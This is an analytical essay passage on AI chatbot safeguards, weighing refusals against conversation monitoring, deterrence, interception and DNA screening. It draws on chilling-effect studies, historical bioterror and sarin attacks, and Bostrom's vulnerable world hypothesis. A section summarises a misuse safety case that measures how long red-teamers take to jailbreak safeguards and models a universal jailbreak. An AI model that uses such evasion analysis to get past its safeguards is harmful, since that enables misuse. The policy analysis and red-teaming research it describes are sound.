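In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He fitted a trend to their monthly views from January 2012 and tested whether its level and slope changed in June 2013. Views had been rising until then, but they fell by between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and kept declining until the data ended in August 2014. Comparison groups of less sensitive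 articles showed no similar break.

Something other than Snowden's disclosures could explain part of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism, which would then have faded anyway. The view counts excluded mobile phones as readers were switching to them, though this affected the comparison articles too. With so few articles, one news event can also distort the total. Penney repeated the analysis without the Hamas article, which had a jump in views during fighting in Gaza.

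In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (first circulated in 2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends to track 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Raters had scored the terms on several measures, including how likely they were to get someone into trouble with the government. After the 2013 Snowden disclosures, American searches for the terms rated most likely to cause such trouble fell by about 2.2 percentage points. A later version with more countries found that people outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

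Google Trends measures a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the figure can fall because people are searching more for something else. Some people may also have made the same searches on DuckDuckGo, which gained users after the disclosures, and that would not be a loss to free inquiry. The effect is also far smaller than the one Penney found. The two studies make it likely that some people drew back, but no one could apply their figures to a chatbot.

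Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) avoided the problem of other events affecting the results by running an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them about government monitoring before showing them a Facebook post on American air strikes. The reminder made participants less willing to voice an opinion they thought unpopular if they considered such monitoring justified. However, she measured only what people said they would do, and her study, like the others, concerned government spying.

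Direct evidence about chatbots is thinner. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that users censor themselves when they are unsure their chats are confidential, and EFF (2025) expects people to avoid using AI to learn or seek help if the law doesn't protect their privacy. DuckDuckGo's survey found that many people already confide in chatbots, which seems to count against this, but also that users know little about what companies do with their chats, and monitoring can't deter people who are unaware of it. Self-censorship may grow as more arrests make the news. The AZB mentions an Australian study in which children seemed more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult, so some of the lost conversations could be important.

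Businesses read the terms, and many have already given up Claude Fable 5 rather than let Anthropic keep records of their lawful work. A provider could look for a similar reaction among consumers by comparing how often they raise medical, legal or political subjects before and after it announces a new policy on reporting to the police. A tool such as Clio could do the counting, but this would mean analysing still more private conversations.

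### One person refused, everyone recorded

A refusal burdens only the person who asked, while monitoring affects every user, including people whose requests any model would answer, such as a tenant who wants help with a letter to his landlord.

In the earlier example of a million requests, wrongful refusals cost $1 million. Monitoring would cover every request, so its privacy cost would be higher than that if users would pay, on average, more than $1 per request to stay out of the log. Most people would pay nothing to keep a request about a recipe out of the log, but some would pay a lot if the request were about an abortion or an old crime. If better classifiers cut wrongful refusals by 85 per cent, the $1 threshold would fall to 15 cents.

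An average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm from monitoring is distributed. Monitoring has almost no effect on most people, but a few may lose their account or be visited by the police, and they can't prepare because they don't know that anyone is reading. Someone whose request is refused usually knows at once and can rephrase it or try another model.

Refusal systems also have to read every prompt, as supporters of monitoring can point out, but a classifier can block or allow a prompt without storing it, as real-time classifiers do for customers with zero data retention. Monitoring adds a stored copy, a link between everything one person has asked, and human readers.

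Providers also keep many conversations for other reasons, such as training their models and showing users their chat history. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, was unimpressed by OpenAI's appeal to privacy in the copyright case. He says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. If a provider already stores someone's chats for years, searching them for misuse hardly changes the risk of theft or of a court order, but it does add the risk of wrongful suspicion.

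The extra burden of monitoring therefore falls mainly on people who have tried to avoid being recorded by deleting their chats, using temporary ones or paying for a service without logs. A provider that relies on refusal doesn't need records of these people, but one that relies on monitoring does, because a thief would choose the same settings. Most companies now refuse some requests and also monitor users. If a company refused less and relied more on its records, the people it used to refuse would benefit, but everyone else would probably lose some privacy.

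### Which safeguards would help

Deleting logs quickly protects users against staff, thieves, police and litigants. A hacker who copies a 30-day log gets about a twenty-fourth of what a two-year log would hold. But quick deletion also makes the provider miss harmful projects that are carried out slowly. It can keep only flagged conversations for longer, but then the people it flagged by mistake lose the most privacy, so it should delete a conversation as soon as a reviewer clears it. The preservation order showed that a court can override a provider's promise to delete. Google's change to location records protects users better, because the company no longer has any to hand over. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards do something similar for businesses, but not for consumers.

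A warrant requirement helps most if it also limits searches for unknown people. OpenAI's policy requires legal demands to identify the account unambiguously, which should exclude a request for everyone who typed a certain phrase. But a warrant requirement doesn't apply to civil lawsuits, and the police may face no consequences for a defective warrant. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, predicted the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a faulty warrant.

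If companies published their thresholds, a crime novelist would know what leads to a ban or a police report. Not knowing this is probably a large part of what makes people cautious. Plotters could read the thresholds too, but knowing that a company reports credible plans to kill someone would help them very little. Details of how the classifiers work would help them much more.

Telling users that their conversation was reviewed lets them correct a mistake but can also warn the guilty, so a provider might wait until it has closed the case. Even then, some innocent users would be alarmed to learn that a stranger had read their conversation, and might write less freely afterwards.

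Users can't check whether a company keeps these promises, which is the main argument for an independent audit. An auditor with access to the record of who opened which conversation could publish how many conversations the staff read, how many were harmless, how soon the company deleted them, and whether it used the safety log for anything else. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests for content, but not the number of conversations its reviewers opened, which is almost certainly far larger.

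## Whether later consequences can prevent catastrophic misuse

After a man-made epidemic, a trial would come too late and nobody could pay the damages. Later consequences can prevent such a catastrophe only through deterrence or interception. Deterrence works only if the plotter knows about the threat, believes it and cares. Interception can work whatever he believes, but somebody has to notice his project and stop it before he finishes.

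### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. In *Deterrence*, Nagin refines this view, arguing that the most effective deterrent is the certainty of being caught. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier essay of his for policymakers, calls this certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment deters criminals poorly if they think they have little chance of being caught.

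In Becker's simplest formula, a higher penalty can make up for a lower chance of conviction. Nagin's finding suggests that real offenders don't weigh the two this way. Some researchers think severity matters more than most studies show, because the studies test it separately from certainty, and in theory severity works only when combined with certainty. Even if they are right, a severe penalty achieves little when capture is very unlikely.

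A provider can make capture more likely by checking identities and linking accounts, and can make the risk visible by publishing how many people it reports. These measures will worry a plotter much less if he does most of the work with an open-weight model. The research also concerns mainly ordinary crimes, which happen often enough to count. Too few people have tried to kill thousands for comparable figures to exist.

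### Offenders whom punishment does not deter

Many school shooters expect to die in the attack, so the threat of prison is unlikely to deter them. A government's hackers, or a sect that believes the existing order is about to collapse, may expect to win and never face a court. Other offenders think nobody will identify them.

The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. On 27 June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died soon afterwards, and an eighth died years later. The police focused on a local man who had called for help and whose wife had fallen into a coma. Nearly nine months later, on 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 12 people. The police began raiding the sect's buildings within two days, and they obtained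 firm evidence about Matsumoto only through the arrests that followed.

The threat of execution prevented neither attack. Japan had the death penalty at the time of both, and in 2018 it hanged the sect's leader and 12 of his followers. The police investigation may even have hastened the second attack, because the sect had learned that a raid was near and attacked the subway partly to disrupt it. A provider that closes a plotter's account, or tells him that its staff are reviewing his conversations, could also prompt him to act sooner.

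In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case, held over 10,000 interviews and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. In August 2002 the public learned that they were investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent man who had worked at an army laboratory that kept the same strain of anthrax.

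In 2007 new genetic tests traced the spores to a single batch at that laboratory, and Hatfill had never had access to that batch. The investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who had made it, had sent the letters by himself. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later judged that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

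The attacker mailed the letters to the senators three weeks after the first batch, when the authorities had already announced the first anthrax case. The investigation took seven years, so it could not have stopped him between the two mailings. Records of AI conversations might have shortened either investigation if the culprits had used a model under their own names. Neither case shows how often deterrence works, because people who consider an attack and decide against it rarely come to anyone's attention.

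### Why the size of the harm matters

Suppose ten groups a decade attempt a catastrophic attack, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths per decade is

10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

If the threat of punishment deters half of the groups, 5,000 expected deaths remain. Halving burglary would be a great success because society can tolerate the rest, but it can't tolerate an epidemic that kills a million people.

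In the same example, the chance that any of the ten attempts succeeds is only about 1 per cent per decade, even without deterrence. A government that relied on punishment alone would therefore probably see no catastrophe for decades, whether or not its policy worked, so the absence of one would be weak evidence that the policy worked.

Criminal penalties reach their maximum long before the harm becomes catastrophic. A person who has killed five people may already face life in prison or execution, and the law can do little more to someone who has killed a million. With ordinary crimes, the state can make up for limited penalties by catching more offenders, but even certain capture wouldn't deter people who expect to die.

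Refusals can be worth their cost here even if they prevent only a small share of the remaining deaths. If a provider refused a million legitimate virology requests a year, and each refusal cost the user $20, honest users would lose $200 million over a decade. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, refusals would justify that cost by preventing 20 of the remaining 5,000 expected deaths. But if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, only five expected deaths would remain after deterrence, and preventing all five would not justify the cost.

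In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive weapon, even if the authorities were certain to catch everyone who used it.

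Halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by much less than half. If a new weapon were so powerful that one user could ruin civilisation, it wouldn't matter whether 8,000 people or 4,000 wanted to use it. If it took 6,000 users, cutting the number from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent the disaster. Bostrom thinks we should treat each order of magnitude for the number of users needed as about equally likely. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving the number of attackers prevents the disaster in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which matches his estimate of how much the risk would fall. His argument concerns weapons so easy to use that nearly anyone who tried would succeed. When each attempt will probably fail, as in the example of the ten groups, halving the number of attempts halves the risk.

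### How a safety case counts delay

A safeguard can also prevent harm by making a project take so long that the plotter gives up or somebody stops him. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could use such delays to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices with budgets under $30,000 cause large-scale harm. They assume that a novice must work for more than two weeks to have any chance of success.

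The calculation needs three main inputs:

- The time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success after any given amount of work.
- Willingness to pay describes how much time different novices would spend before giving up.
- The evasion cost is the time it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards.

Experts estimate the time-cost curve and the willingness to pay. To find the evasion cost, the developer hires testers, called a red team, who try to make the protected model answer a set of harmful requests. The risk per year is then

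R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend.

Safeguards shift the time-cost curve to the right. If a novice would send Q harmful requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r ÷ Q days. Getting them past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, so

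p(r ÷ Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r ÷ Q) without them.

A novice using the protected model reaches the same chance of success later than he would with an unprotected one, and some novices will have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the model adds.

In a simplified example with invented figures, novices make ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. A novice has no chance of success until he has worked on it for a certain number of days, after which he has a 4 per cent chance.

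| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 5% | 20 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 160 |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 40 |

The model adds 140 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 20 with them. The safeguards make most novices give up, though they don't make success impossible for anyone.

Clymer and colleagues count bans as lost time. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the organisers tell them when they would have lost one and add time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open a new account. Suppose a novice in the table loses ten accounts. If each replacement takes three days, bans cause 30 of the 90 days of delay that the safeguards add. If each takes an hour, bans cause only ten hours of delay, and refusals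 and filters have to cause nearly all the rest.

The imaginary developer also reports the worst cases to the police, but the equations don't account for arrests or the fear of them, so they may underestimate what later consequences achieve. They also show that if the developer answered everything and relied on bans, the novice would get useful answers until the first ban, and more with each new account.

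### How long the provider has to respond

The safety case accounts for the possibility that safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while some novices were halfway through their projects. From then on, the novices progressed as fast as if the model had no safeguards. With the simulation's example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. The safety case assumes that the developer will repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough.

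Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is an arbitrary figure. It would be far too long if the jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a case they leave for future research. They also think the argument is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation covers only novices, so it would not apply to the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases or to a state-sponsored group such as GTG-1002.

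Bostrom names three things that determine whether the authorities can intercept an attack: how long it takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that should stay legal. A rough formula shows how much the time matters. If a provider has a chance w of noticing a project in any week, the project lasts T days and an investigation takes R days, then

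chance of interception = 1 − (1 − w)^((T − R) ÷ 7).

If a provider has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a harmful project each week and needs ten days to investigate, it would intercept a 120-day biological project about 81 per cent of the time and a 60-day one about 53 per cent. It would never intercept a three-hour cyberattack. Even if it could investigate in an hour, it would stop only about one such attack in 800.

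These figures are probably too high for the biological project, because a plotter who avoids detection in the first week may keep avoiding it. They are probably too low for the cyberattack, because an attack at machine speed produces bursts of activity that software can recognise. But the software would have to stop the attack without waiting for a human reviewer, and if a model stops halfway through a task because a classifier flagged it, that is a form of refusal.

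Some answers are dangerous as soon as the user has them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, said that someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect killed people with sarin, but its biological programme failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes that programme as the most extensive that any non-state group has run.

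A trained chemist might therefore need only one answer from a model, whereas a novice in biology might ask questions for months. Closing the chemist's account would not take the recipe away from him, and as in the hydrogen-bomb case, information is very hard to contain once it is out. The provider could no longer stop him by itself, but he would still have to buy chemicals and make the weapon, so the police could stop him if someone read the log in time and told them.

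### How much models help

Refusals prevent little if the model adds little to what a plotter can find elsewhere. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

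Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of those without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. The models still seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. That group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

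Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

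The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using models, and they used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

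The trial gives more reason to think that providers can intercept misuse than that answering is harmless. After 39 four-hour sessions, only nine of the 153 participants had completed the central tasks. A novice who still needs a model's help after two months gives the provider many chances to notice him, but an expert may need only a few answers, which would give the provider fewer chances.

Developers' assessments from 2026 give more reason to worry about experts. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Cyberattacks also leave a reviewer less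 time to act than other kinds of misuse.

These are the companies' judgements of their own products, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by October. If newer models help novices much more than 2025 models did, refusing dangerous requests prevents more harm. Reviewers would also have less time to detect a project, because the novice would finish it sooner.

### Refusals fail too

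Supporters of the after-the-fact approach can reply that refusals also fail. Clymer and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which the American and British safety institutes found existing models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Safeguards have improved since then, but a refusal still doesn't stop a plotter from using a model that he runs on his own computer.

Monitoring may still catch a plotter who gets past the AI's refusals, because the log usually contains several suspicious attempts he made first.

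### Arrest before the harm

The law can punish people before a disaster happens. Under American federal law, a person who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempts to, can go to prison for life. Britain has the same maximum sentence for preparing an act of terrorism. These laws follow Shavell's logic of penalising the dangerous act instead of the harm. They help even against people whom no sentence would deter, because the police can arrest them during their preparations.

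Prosecutors still have to prove what the preparations were for, which would be difficult if the only evidence were a series of technical questions, as in Anthropic's biology cases. A laboratory full of equipment, a list of targets or a message to an accomplice would be much stronger evidence, but such evidence may appear late in the project, and the provider may never see it.

### Screening DNA orders

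Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most people would have to order it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before they deliver. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make synthetic DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine.

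Screening of DNA orders works whichever model the plotter used, including an open-weight one. An order for part of a dangerous virus is also stronger evidence of a person's plans than a question about the virus. Screening burdens only people who order DNA, who are far fewer than the people whose conversations an AI provider would have to record.

A plotter can look for a company that doesn't screen its orders, or try to disguise what he is ordering. Software can help redesign a toxin so that its gene no longer resembles the one in the database, and companies then have to improve their screening. If he orders harmless-looking pieces and assembles them himself, he needs skills that most novices lack. In Hong and colleagues' trial, DNA assembly had a particularly low completion rate, even though the researchers supplied the pieces.

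DNA screening would not have prevented either of the historical attacks. The anthrax in the letters came from an existing laboratory stock, and sarin contains no DNA. Each dangerous technology needs its own checks, and a cyberattack may not require any physical purchase to screen.

### Bostrom's case for preventive surveillance

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world, and scientists could not have explained the danger without spreading the method. Sooner or later, some people would have used it to destroy cities.

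Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

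If anybody could use such a weapon, he argues, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept everyone who began to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would wear around the neck. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and send suspicious scenes to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that watching the entire world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

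Such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would risk totalitarianism, since a later government could switch the system on. He also expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier monitoring example, banning 12 innocent people from a chatbot for every plotter seemed excessive.

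Bostrom did not recommend the tags. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper describes what a general defence against such technologies would require and leaves others to weigh the overall benefits and dangers.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do. Both remarks are older than the language models that now worry biologists, so they are little evidence of what such models may change. Still, anyone who proposes global surveillance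 should have better evidence than a thought experiment.

Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. Bostrom says almost nothing about the second kind, arguing that people already know the dangers of surveillance. Hanson replies that someone who looks for new benefits of government power should look for new dangers too.

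*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom's argument holds even if only a few do, provided the weapon is easy enough to make. The small number of would-be attackers is much more reassuring for weapons that still require a laboratory, a team and months of work.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković treats the number of such people as something policy can change. He fears that oppressive surveillance would turn more people against humanity. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and would make surveillance partly self-defeating.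 Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can find the dangerous ones and control research on them before anyone completes it.

Bostrom doesn't expect much from keeping dangerous information secret either. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because other people will rediscover what the censor hides. A model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon is at best a stopgap for the same reason. But he thinks a short delay can help, and governments could use the time to prepare vaccines and extend the screening of DNA orders. Gaining that time by refusing a narrow group of requests would restrict people's freedom far less than the surveillance he describes.
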